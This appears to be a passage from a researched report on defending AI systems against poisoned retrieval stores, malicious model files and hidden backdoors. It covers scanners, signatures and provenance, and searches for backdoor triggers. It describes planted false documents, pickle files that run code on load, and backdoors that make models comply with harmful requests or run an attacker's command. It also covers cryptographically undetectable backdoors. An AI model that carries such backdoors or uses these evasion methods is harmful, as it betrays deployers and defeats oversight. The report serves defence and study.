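### Agreement across documents

Other defences accept that a false document may be in the store and try to limit its influence. RobustRAG has the model consider the retrieved passages in separate groups and then combines the answers by a vote. If $c$ groups support the correct answer and $m$ support the false one, a simple majority vote gives the correct answer only when

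$$c > m.$$

AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge. The table shows how both performed in the experiments by Zhurekbay and colleagues. Each figure is the highest success rate, in per cent, that any of the five one-document attacks achieved on Natural Questions.

| Model | No defence | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 20 | 77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 88 | 18 | 52 |
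| GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 16 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 21 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 | 10 | 62 |

Voting was the more reliable defence, but some attacks still succeeded on more than 40 per cent of HotpotQA questions. These questions require combining facts from several articles, which a model that reads passages separately may fail to do. Voting also needs several documents to contain the correct answer. If only one page of a manual gives a torque setting, one planted page is enough for a tie. AstuteRAG has a related weakness when a company uses it, because the model has probably never learned the private facts in the company's documents.

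Telling the model to be sceptical gave mixed results. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, sceptical instructions cut the best attack's success rate from 92 to 20 per cent on GPT-5.2, but only from 89 to 86 per cent on Mistral-7B. Dahal and Xiong found that a short instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B endorsed the false answer from 35 to 61 per cent.

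They also found that a defence can create new errors. TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, appeared to prevent 20 false answers on HotpotQA and introduce 20 others. When the researchers read the 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and six of the new errors. TrustRAG worked better against five planted passages, reducing the number of false answers from 96 to 32 as measured by string matching. A detector that relied on retrieval scores worked worse against five, catching 59 of 60 false answers when the model read one planted passage and none when it read five. A company that chooses a defence from a single published success rate could easily choose the wrong one for its own store.

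### Weights and store compared

The table compares typical attacks on weights with typical attacks on a store.

| | Changing the weights | Changing the data store |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Around \$100 for a model of moderate size, much more for full training of a large one | A few LLM queries per text, or none if a person writes it |
| Access | Entry to the developer's systems, or users who adopt the attacker's file | Permission to write to the store or to a page that it takes in |
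| Reach | Everyone who runs the model, whenever the trigger appears | Usually one store and a few questions, though a popular public page can affect several systems |
| Durability | Until the company replaces the model, unless fine-tuning or compression removes the change earlier | Until somebody corrects the text, even if the company replaces the model |
| Visibility | No readable statement of the hidden rule | Readable text that may look ordinary |
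| Repair | Replace the model, or retrain it without knowing whether that worked | Restore the earlier text and update the stored vectors and any copies |

Suppose 300 employees and contractors at the manufacturer described earlier can edit the shared drive that holds its maintenance manuals, and one contractor wants the assistant to give a wrong torque setting for a particular pump. The contractor can write one false service note in a few minutes. A backdoor in the model would take more effort and be less certain to work, because the company would first have to adopt the tampered model file, and the backdoor would then have to override the correct manual page in the model's input.

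The company could move its safety-critical manuals to a store where an engineer approves each change. Checking 40 changes a week at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours. The contractor would then have to get a false torque setting past an engineer who knows the pump. An outsider with no account might find it cheaper to publish a tampered model and hope the company downloads it.

If a false note gets through anyway, the engineer can restore the previous version the same day and use the retrieval log to find the technicians who received the wrong setting. If the fault is in the model's weights, the company can install another model, but it has no record of which answers were affected and would have to check every answer that might have caused harm.

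## What do file scans, signatures and records of origin establish?

Before the manufacturer installs a replacement model, its reviewer can check the file format, scan for malicious code, confirm who published the files and trace their origin, all without running the model. These checks work well against malware and substituted files, but they reveal very little about behaviour learned in the weights.

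### Why opening a model file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and developers have often used it to share models. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python carries out when a program loads the file. To rebuild a layer of a network, for example, the instructions import the code for that kind of layer, supply its settings and call it. But they can also call code that has nothing to do with models. An attacker can include a call to a function that runs operating-system commands, and the computer will run those commands as the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

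Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores no instructions. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and position of every array, followed by the numbers. A program that opens the file only has to copy numbers into memory. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the format guarantees no remote code execution.

The safetensors guarantee covers the weights file but not the rest of the repository. Some models need Python code from the uploader, which runs with the user's permissions. The fake Privacy Filter spread its malware through a loading script. Chat templates can also be used in an attack. In the November campaign, the attackers used the template in a GGUF file to make the model recommend a malicious command, even though GGUF, like safetensors, is a data format. A safetensors file can also contain the weights of a backdoored model.

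Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company that bans pickle would therefore lose access to some reputable models but could still use most popular repositories.

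### How reliable are the scanners on hosting sites?

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them. Of the 9,544 pickle-based files in Qin and colleagues' sample, the site had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, and used a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. The 685 unlabelled files were harmless too. The researchers did not inspect the files labelled "safe", so the study does not show how many malicious files the scans miss.

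They then ran three scanners, including PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on these 706 harmless files and on nine attack files that researchers had built to expose weaknesses.

| Scanner | Files it could scan (%) | Harmless files flagged, of those scanned (%) | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8 | 4.2 | 0 of 9 |
| PickleScan | 97.5 | 25.4 | 2 of 9 |
| Fickling | 98.3 | 99.6 | 0 of 9 |

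A scanner can miss an attack if it looks for instructions in different places from the program that later loads the model. But the nine files were test cases for such weaknesses, so they don't indicate what share of real malware gets through. The harmless files were also unusual, since Hugging Face had no valid result for most of them. PickleScan did better on an older collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that it flagged 16 of the harmless files and missed five of the malicious ones, about 6 per cent in each case.

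Even a modest rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when malicious files are rare. If a share $\pi$ of files is malicious, and a scanner detects a share $t$ of those and flags a share $f$ of harmless files, then the chance that a flagged file is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 10 files in 10,000 are malicious and the scanner detects all 10. At PickleScan's false alarm rate of 25.4 per cent, it would also flag about 2,540 harmless files, so about one alarm in 250 would be genuine. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the scanner's alarms.

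Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, also called DITTO, to reduce this burden. It follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and records what each suspicious function would have done. A language model then judges whether those actions are normal when loading a model. DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in a set of 1,051 and flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. In the example above, about one alarm in eight would be genuine. But the team compiled the test set itself and included attacks that it had designed DITTO to detect, so the scanner may do worse on unfamiliar malware.

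Reviewers can also watch what a file does when it runs on an isolated machine. ModelShield, the detector in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. The paper attributes 23 of these misses to files that did nothing malicious when they ran. Another was a harmless file mislabeled as malicious, which Qin and colleagues had also removed from their data. A stricter option is a loader that carries out only approved instructions, but one such loader, PickleBall, refused to open 51 of the 252 harmless files.

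Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most severe label that any of them gives, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes. If $m$ scanners each flag a share $f$ of harmless files, independently of one another, the share with at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

Four scanners that each flag 5 per cent would together flag 18.5 per cent. In the same study, two scanners flagged harmless models in Keras, another model format, because the models contained a kind of layer that can hold custom code. PickleScan detected none of the study's own attack files. Another scanner detected one of the attacks, after its maker had added a rule in response to a vulnerability the researchers had published. Scanners of this kind are best at finding attack methods that somebody has already reported. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warns companies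 against treating a repository scan as a guarantee of safety.

### Comparing hashes

A clean scan does not establish that a file is the one the developer released. A reviewer can check this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. The commonly used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's billions of weights alters the file's digest just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as a given one.

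The reviewer computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with an expected digest. If the digest came from the developer, a match means that the file is the official one. But if an attacker published both a tampered file and the expected digest, the comparison succeeds whatever the file contains. As Tanveer writes, a checksum's value as evidence of origin depends on how the reviewer authenticates the expected digest.

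The reviewer should therefore get the digest from the developer's own site or from an earlier trusted copy, not from the page that offers the file. This would defeat a malicious mirror, one of the delivery routes that Fogel and colleagues propose for *BadEngram*.

A mismatch does not prove tampering, because harmless changes also alter the digest. A quantized copy never matches the full-precision original. If the developer published only full-precision weights, the manufacturer can verify those and quantize them itself, so it does not have to trust a volunteer's conversion.

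### Signing a model

With digests, the reviewer needs a trustworthy source for each new release. With digital signatures, the reviewer needs one only for the developer's public key, which then works for every release signed with the matching private key. In RSA, one common scheme, the developer uses a private number $d$ to compute a signature $s$ from the digest $h$, and anyone can check it with the public numbers $n$ and $e$:

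$$s = h^d \bmod n, \qquad s^e \bmod n = h.$$

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. With $n = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$ and a digest of 4, the signature is the remainder when $4^7 = 16{,}384$ is divided by 33, which is 16. The reviewer computes $16^3 = 4{,}096$, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If an attacker alters the file so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. An attacker could work out $d$ here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real keys use values of $n$ with more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor with today's computers, and real schemes also process the digest further before signing it.

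A model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard for signing them together, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signer lists the files and their digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. If the manifest includes the chat template, changing the template invalidates the signature. The signature goes in a separate file, so developers don't have to repackage their models.

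The standard accepts several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates and bare keys (OpenSSF, 2025). Signers can also use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. Developers can search such a log for signatures that someone else made in their name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the user checks whether the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and whether the model has changed since signing.

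The reviewer has to know which identity to expect, because anyone can produce a valid signature in their own name. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the expected identity and the service that confirms it. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their repository, and the check would have failed only for users who entered OpenAI's as the expected identity. In a name takeover, a signature check would expose the substituted file unless the attacker also had the original owner's key or account.

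A valid signature also doesn't show whether the key used to make it was authorised or stolen, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains. The article covers a related standard, which keeps weights encrypted until a customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions.

Some large hosting sites have adopted OpenSSF's standard. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated the standard. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many open-weight models had signatures in 2026. A developer's signature doesn't cover copies that other people later fine-tune or compress. Those people would have to sign their own versions, and a company has little reason to trust the signature of a volunteer it has never heard of.

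### Tracing a model's origin

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries, preferably with versions and digests. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, a company with accurate lists can find every system that depends on that model. Some entries are far easier for a reviewer to check than others.

| Entry | How a reviewer can check it |
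|---|---|
| Files and digests | Recompute the digests |
| Publisher | Verify the signature against a known identity |
| Base model | Compare the weights with those of the named model |
| Compression tool and settings | Repeat the conversion and compare the results |
| Fine-tuning data | Obtain the data and repeat the training, at least approximately |
| Pre-training data | Usually impossible |

Software can compile such records but cannot supply missing facts. NVIDIA offers a toolkit that reads a model's code and documentation and writes a model card compatible with CycloneDX, a common format for bills of materials. In NVIDIA's tests on third-party models, the cards were 76 per cent accurate, but this fell to 28 per cent when the models had no documentation. The toolkit also relies on what uploaders write, so it may repeat a false claim about a base model.

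Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used Hugging Face's records of base models to build their family trees of models. These records have the same weakness, because an attacker can name a respected base model or leave the field empty.

The weights provide independent evidence. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short distance from its starting point, whereas two models trained separately from random starting values have largely unrelated weights. A simple test treats corresponding matrices $A$ and $B$ as long lists of numbers and measures the cosine of the angle between them:

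$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_iB_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}.$$

If fine-tuning adds a change one per cent as large as the original matrix and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned matrices is 0.99995. For two unrelated random matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, its magnitude is typically about 0.0002. Trained weights are not purely random, but the gap is wide enough to reveal many false claims about a base model. NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench collection includes software that Cisco contributed for tracing a model's origin, according to IT之家's *助力 AI 管控：英伟达推出 Model Risk Bench 模型风险评估套件*.

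A high cosine suggests that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first or whether the changes between them are harmless. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is descended from Alibaba's model, and a test of descent would presumably confirm that. The test would also fail to link a student model to its teacher if the student was trained only on the teacher's answers, because the student has its own weights.

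### What undisclosed training data prevents

Reviewers can check some ordinary software by compiling the published source code and comparing the result's digest with that of the released program. They can sometimes check a quantized model the same way if the uploader names the tool and settings. They cannot check a base model this way without the training data. Even with the data, they would have to pay for a complete training run, and small differences in how parallel processors order their calculations would probably produce slightly different weights.

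If investigators discovered a trigger, disclosure of the training data would still help them find the documents that introduced it and identify other models trained on those documents. Landay, quoted by Stanford HAI, a university research institute, says companies would have to hand over their training data before outsiders could test, reproduce or challenge the work.

California's AB-2013 and the EU AI Act now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and NVIDIA cites both laws as reasons why developers need better records. A summary may reveal that a developer used a certain web archive, but not which of its pages contain planted text.

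### "Provenance before behavior"

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces it as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. Its advice on tampered models is to "establish provenance before behavior". Help Net Security reports that this means using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file received is the one originally published. If a model has no signature, the company running it should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

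The guidance justifies this order as follows: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." This is strictly correct, because two different files can give the same answers to any finite set of questions. For example, Tanveer's reference prompts did not distinguish his edited copy of Phi-2 from the original, but comparing the files' digests would have done so in seconds.

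Tests can still show that a file is *not* what its publisher claims. If a model repeatedly answers differently from the official one under identical settings, the reviewer has reason to reject it. Customers who use a model through an API have no file to hash, so the model's behaviour is one of the few kinds of evidence they have about whether the provider has changed it.

Microsoft and NVIDIA's order is also practical, because test results apply only to the version tested. When the attackers in the November campaign updated their file with the malicious template, a reviewer who had recorded the first version's digest would have seen that the earlier tests no longer applied. The guidance recommends watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, which would also reveal such an update.

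Likewise, a good public safety rating for an official model does not cover a stranger's modified copy with a similar name. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public safety leaderboard now uses the two companies' risk categories and tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests.

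Signatures and digests help a company follow the eight cyber agencies' advice to use trusted providers. They do not overcome the difficulty of auditing weights, which Vassilev and colleagues raise in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

A signature cannot establish how a model behaves, because a developer who doesn't know that poisoned data or an insider has altered the model will sign it as usual.

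Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2024, when a backdoor came to light in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. According to Tanveer, the attacker had spent about two years gaining trust within the project and had become a maintainer with the right to sign releases. The tampered releases carried valid signatures, so checking the signatures would not have revealed the backdoor. An engineer discovered it after noticing unusually slow logins.

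Changes to a model can be small enough for an insider to make shortly before release. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* describes research in which editing ten of a network's neurons could make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The altered model passed all the evaluations. Microsoft has not seen the technique in real attacks, but its researchers warn that companies should protect the weights of models they develop as well as those they download.

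In the TrojanRAG scenario, the attacker openly publishes the retriever and does not need to steal a key or corrupt a developer. The file's digest would match, its signature would be valid and an accurate record of origin would name the attacker. The manufacturer would learn from these checks only that the file came from that publisher and had not changed since publication.

A signature can still increase the attacker's risk. If investigators later find the backdoor, a signature tied to a real person or company helps them identify who released it, and a public log makes the release harder to deny. An insider who needs the developer's signature also has to get past whoever controls the signing key. But anonymous uploaders can avoid these risks by leaving their files unsigned or signing them with a throwaway account, and they lose only the users who insist on a publisher they already know.

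## Can testing a model's behaviour reveal a hidden trigger?

A valid signature doesn't show how a model behaves. The most direct way for a reviewer to check is to ask the model questions and read its answers. This works well for finding common faults, but a backdoor causes a fault only when its trigger is present, and the reviewer doesn't know the trigger.

### The number of possible triggers

If a tokenizer has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of possible triggers of $k$ tokens is

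$$N = V^k.$$

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. At 1,000 tests a second, trying every token would take 30 seconds, every ordered pair ten days, and all $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ ordered sequences of three about 850 years. Many recent models have larger vocabularies. DeepSeek-V3's has roughly 130,000 tokens, so trying every sequence of three at the same rate would take about 70,000 years.

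A search can be much shorter if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. Li, Yang and colleagues planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." in five small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. With the phrase present, the models labelled at least 98 per cent of negative reviews as positive. The team's search scores every single token, keeps the best 20, tries adding each of the other tokens to them, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, it examines at most about 4.8 million candidates instead of 27 trillion. The word "seriously" reached the top five in all five models, and the full phrase came first in one model and second in another.

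This search needs a list of the model's possible answers and a few correctly labelled examples of each. A film-review classifier has two answers, but an assistant that writes free text has no such list, and the team left that case for later work. The team also had to stop the search from mistaking ordinary words for triggers, since a word like "magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive" in any competent model.

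### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of ordinary questions, and a reviewer asks it $n$ of them at random. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the manufacturer's reviewer asks the model 10,000 of the technicians' real questions and finds no fault, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than three in 10,000 such questions.

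The bound applies to an average over ordinary questions, which a rare trigger barely affects. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary question in a billion and always works, $p$ is one in a billion. The reviewer would have to ask roughly three billion questions to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it. But an attacker who can put the trigger into a customer's e-mail can activate the backdoor at will. The 10,000 clean answers are therefore compatible with an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

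The bound also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. That assumption fails for the "Current year: 2024" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Tests with 2023 in the prompt would miss the backdoor, but in 2024 every prompt that states the date would contain the trigger. A reviewer who thought of dates could easily repeat the same questions with 50 different years. Testing can thus find triggers that a reviewer can guess, and dates and company names are easier to guess than arbitrary strings.

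### Searching when the harmful behaviour is known

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a much larger scale in *ToxScreen*. They produced roughly 800 tampered models by fine-tuning backdoors into six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean counterpart for each configuration. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label harmful messages as safe. Others made its tone strongly negative, either in general or towards Elon Musk. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden and questions written in Gen-Z slang. In the Musk case, the topic itself was the trigger.

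The defender in this study has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a reference model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether the model contains a backdoor. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a search is hopeless unless the defender knows the behaviour. Every model contains countless harmless conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, and a search for any conditional rule would find those too.

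The table gives the attack success rate (%) of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model in *ToxScreen*, followed by the same model's rate without the trigger.

| Objective | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Label harmful messages as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
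| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Hostility to one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Some of these backdoors hardly worked, and no behavioural search could be expected to find a trigger that does nothing.

The most successful search was also the simplest. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. That requires about 3.6 million answers, which would take about an hour at 1,000 answers a second. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17.

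However, Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in the pool of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore measured whether a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it, but not whether the tester would try it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000 would have an 18 per cent chance of including a given token. A tester could instead try the whole vocabulary in five to six hours at the same speed. But a five-token phrase is one of about $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ possible sequences, and a random pool would almost certainly not contain it.

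Even when the pool includes the trigger, an effective backdoor does not guarantee that the ranking will recover it, contrary to the paper's summary. In OLMo, the trigger for mislabelling harmful messages ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that kind worked every time. In Qwen's mislabelling test, the planted token ranked first, but this meant little because 97 per cent of the random tokens also changed the label. Qwen hardly ever made this mistake without an added token, so it may have learned to react to almost any extra token.

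Random tokens also caused trouble in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor for harmful requests, where the median token had an attack success rate of 53 per cent. Suppose that every random token had a true rate of 53 per cent. With 150 prompts per token, the measured rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53\times 0.47}{150}} \approx 0.041.$$

The highest of 24,000 such measurements would typically be about four standard deviations above the average, at around 69 per cent. So a candidate that scored 65 per cent would be no evidence of a planted trigger, even though the score would look impressive on its own.

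The team also tried searches that follow the model's gradients. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), estimates which token swaps would make a chosen answer more likely, tests the most promising ones and repeats. The team used it to look for a five-token string that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The team reports that none of its three gradient-based methods found the planted trigger, although the paper describes only two of them. They found jailbreaks instead, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor. Many strings lead to "Sure, here is", and nothing in the search favours the attacker's.

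A reviewer may not need the exact trigger to reject a model. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if so many random strings can jailbreak it. They also found that the tampered models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed from the clean models' scores by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other tests barely changed. But the defender in their scenario has no clean model to compare against, and so couldn't detect this shift.

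A search can also be easier when inputs similar to the trigger activate the same behaviour. A model trained to react to names for Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97 per cent, so a tester who tried famous politicians would find something wrong without naming the right one. The hostility to Musk is harder to find this way, because no added token activates it and the tester must already suspect that he is the target. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which may be impossible to describe in a few tokens.

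An earlier version of this work, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, was more pessimistic. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques could flag tampered models but none reliably revealed the backdoors, and that a search was likely to find jailbreaks instead. According to the blog post, the pool at that stage contained 12,000 random tokens plus a list of chosen trigger candidates, and Qwen's planted trigger ranked near the middle. Two gradient searches recovered no triggers, while a scan that also used the model's internal calculations recovered 42 per cent. The later paper's more hopeful summary therefore rests largely on the token ranking, a test in which the researchers included the trigger among the candidates.

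### Searching when the behaviour is unknown too

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle in which participants knew that three models contained backdoors, but not what the backdoors did. Each model was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. Participants could download the weights or use an API that returned both answers and internal activations. They also received a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

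According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's report, the organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU hours training the backdoors. At an assumed rental price of \$2 an hour, that would be \$40,000, or about \$13,000 per model. This is far more than the \$100 or so that researchers have paid to tamper with smaller models, but a small sum for a company or a government.

Two entrants report that, according to Jane Street, about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor, three fully identified the backdoor in the first large model, and nobody identified the other two. Jane Street has not disclosed the triggers for those two.

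The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the organisers found this trigger was broader than they had intended, and that a general mention of pi often worked too. In the first large model, the trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. Given a grid drawn with dots and the letter O, the model worked through the cells and wrote out the next position.

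*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* describes how this backdoor was found on the last day of the contest, after work with prompts and activations had failed to reveal it. A comparison of the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 pointed to tokens such as "O" and ".O", and another language model then suggested grids. The behaviour disappeared when the prompt began with "Solve this:" or when the grid used the letter X. Thinking of grids was harder than testing them, since there are only 512 three-by-three grids of dots and Os, and a tester could try them all in about half a second at the speed assumed earlier.

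One behavioural method did work on the warm-up model, but it required the original model for comparison. The author of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* and a friend gave both models the same nearly empty prompt and scored each possible next token $t$ by how much more the suspect model favoured it:

$$\text{score}(t) = \log p_{\text{suspect}}(t) - \log p_{\text{original}}(t).$$

They extended the text with high-scoring tokens and repeated the comparison. After about 100 tokens, several of the best texts contained the golden ratio, which an analysis of the weights had also suggested. GCG quickly found short triggers for this output that included the word "pi". It probably did better here than in *ToxScreen* because very few ordinary inputs make a model recite the golden ratio in words.

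The same comparison on the large models produced encyclopaedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German. The two entrants eventually proposed a long string of mixed words and symbols as the trigger for each model. Two sensible controls supported their answers. The search found no reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when they looked for one model's supposed output in another model. But their answer for the first model has nothing to do with the Game of Life, so the search had apparently found a real difference between the models other than the planted backdoor.

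Other entrants also found convincing answers that turned out to be wrong. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solving all three large models after six weeks and more than 5,000 recorded tests. Kruger found that the first model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but complied when the prompt gave the date as October 2025. It did not comply when he tried other months of 2025, or October in three other years. When Jane Street published the results in May, he added a correction saying that all his answers were wrong. He now attributes the effect to the models' tendency to play along with a role.

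Another false lead looked even more like a real attack. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first model for a program that checks a user's password. When the prompt contained only the request, the program used hashed passwords, the safer design. When a line before the request gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the program compared plain passwords, and when the year was 2026, it used hashes again. This resembles the insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but replacing the year line with "Hello." also produced the insecure version, and none of these was the official trigger.

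Such results can arise without a backdoor because every word of a prompt slightly changes the probabilities of the answers. If two answers are almost equally likely, an irrelevant word can decide between them. Kruger advises measuring how often unrelated prompts produce the same effect before calling anything a trigger. Testing the candidate trigger on a different model also helps. The entrant with the password example had a promising trigger for the second model until the same prompt worked on the first.

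The puzzle was easier than a company's review because entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare it with the original. A company may have neither advantage. The puzzle was harder in that a backdoor could involve something as unexpected as the Game of Life, whereas a company mostly worries about recognisable harms such as leaked passwords. Many entrants also worked in their spare time with little computing power, so their failure on two models does not show that a well-funded team would fail.

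### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better searches might have solved more of the puzzle, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) established a mathematical limit to what searching can achieve. In the paper's scenario, a company pays a second firm to train a classifier, such as one that decides on loan applications. The second firm wants to be able to reverse any decision later by slightly altering the application.

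"Undetectable" has a precise meaning in their work. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $D$ any efficient algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such $D$,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ measures the length of the attacker's secret key and $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/\lambda$. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing. A tester with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

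The first theorem concerns black-box access and applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which developers also use to sign model files. The backdoored classifier changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. A tester who found an input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagreed would have forged a signature. This is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, even for a tester with both versions of the model. If a random input passes the signature check with probability $2^{-128}$, a tester trying 1,000 inputs a second would need around $10^{28}$ years on average to find one that passes, compared with 850 years for the three-token trigger.

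A signature check also gives a search no clues, because a signature that is almost right fails just as a random string does. In the film-review models, by contrast, the single word "seriously" had some effect, which led the search to the full phrase.

The second theorem allows the tester white-box access and even the training data, but it covers only simple models, such as random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The first layer of these models consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the dishonest firm draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern. The proofs assume that certain problems have no efficient solution, including a lattice problem related to modern encryption and, for the networks with one hidden layer, finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe such assumptions but have not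 proved them.

Neither theorem proves that an ordinary trained transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. The proof about fixed random layers does not apply to transformers, which learn almost all their parameters. An attacker could in principle add a signature check to a transformer, and the black-box theorem would then apply, but a reviewer with the weights might notice the addition. The theorems also describe backdoors that an expert builds deliberately, and do not show that planted web pages or a short fine-tuning run could teach a model to verify signatures. The backdoors that researchers have trained into language models tend to leak, as in the examples of the pi trigger and the politicians' names.

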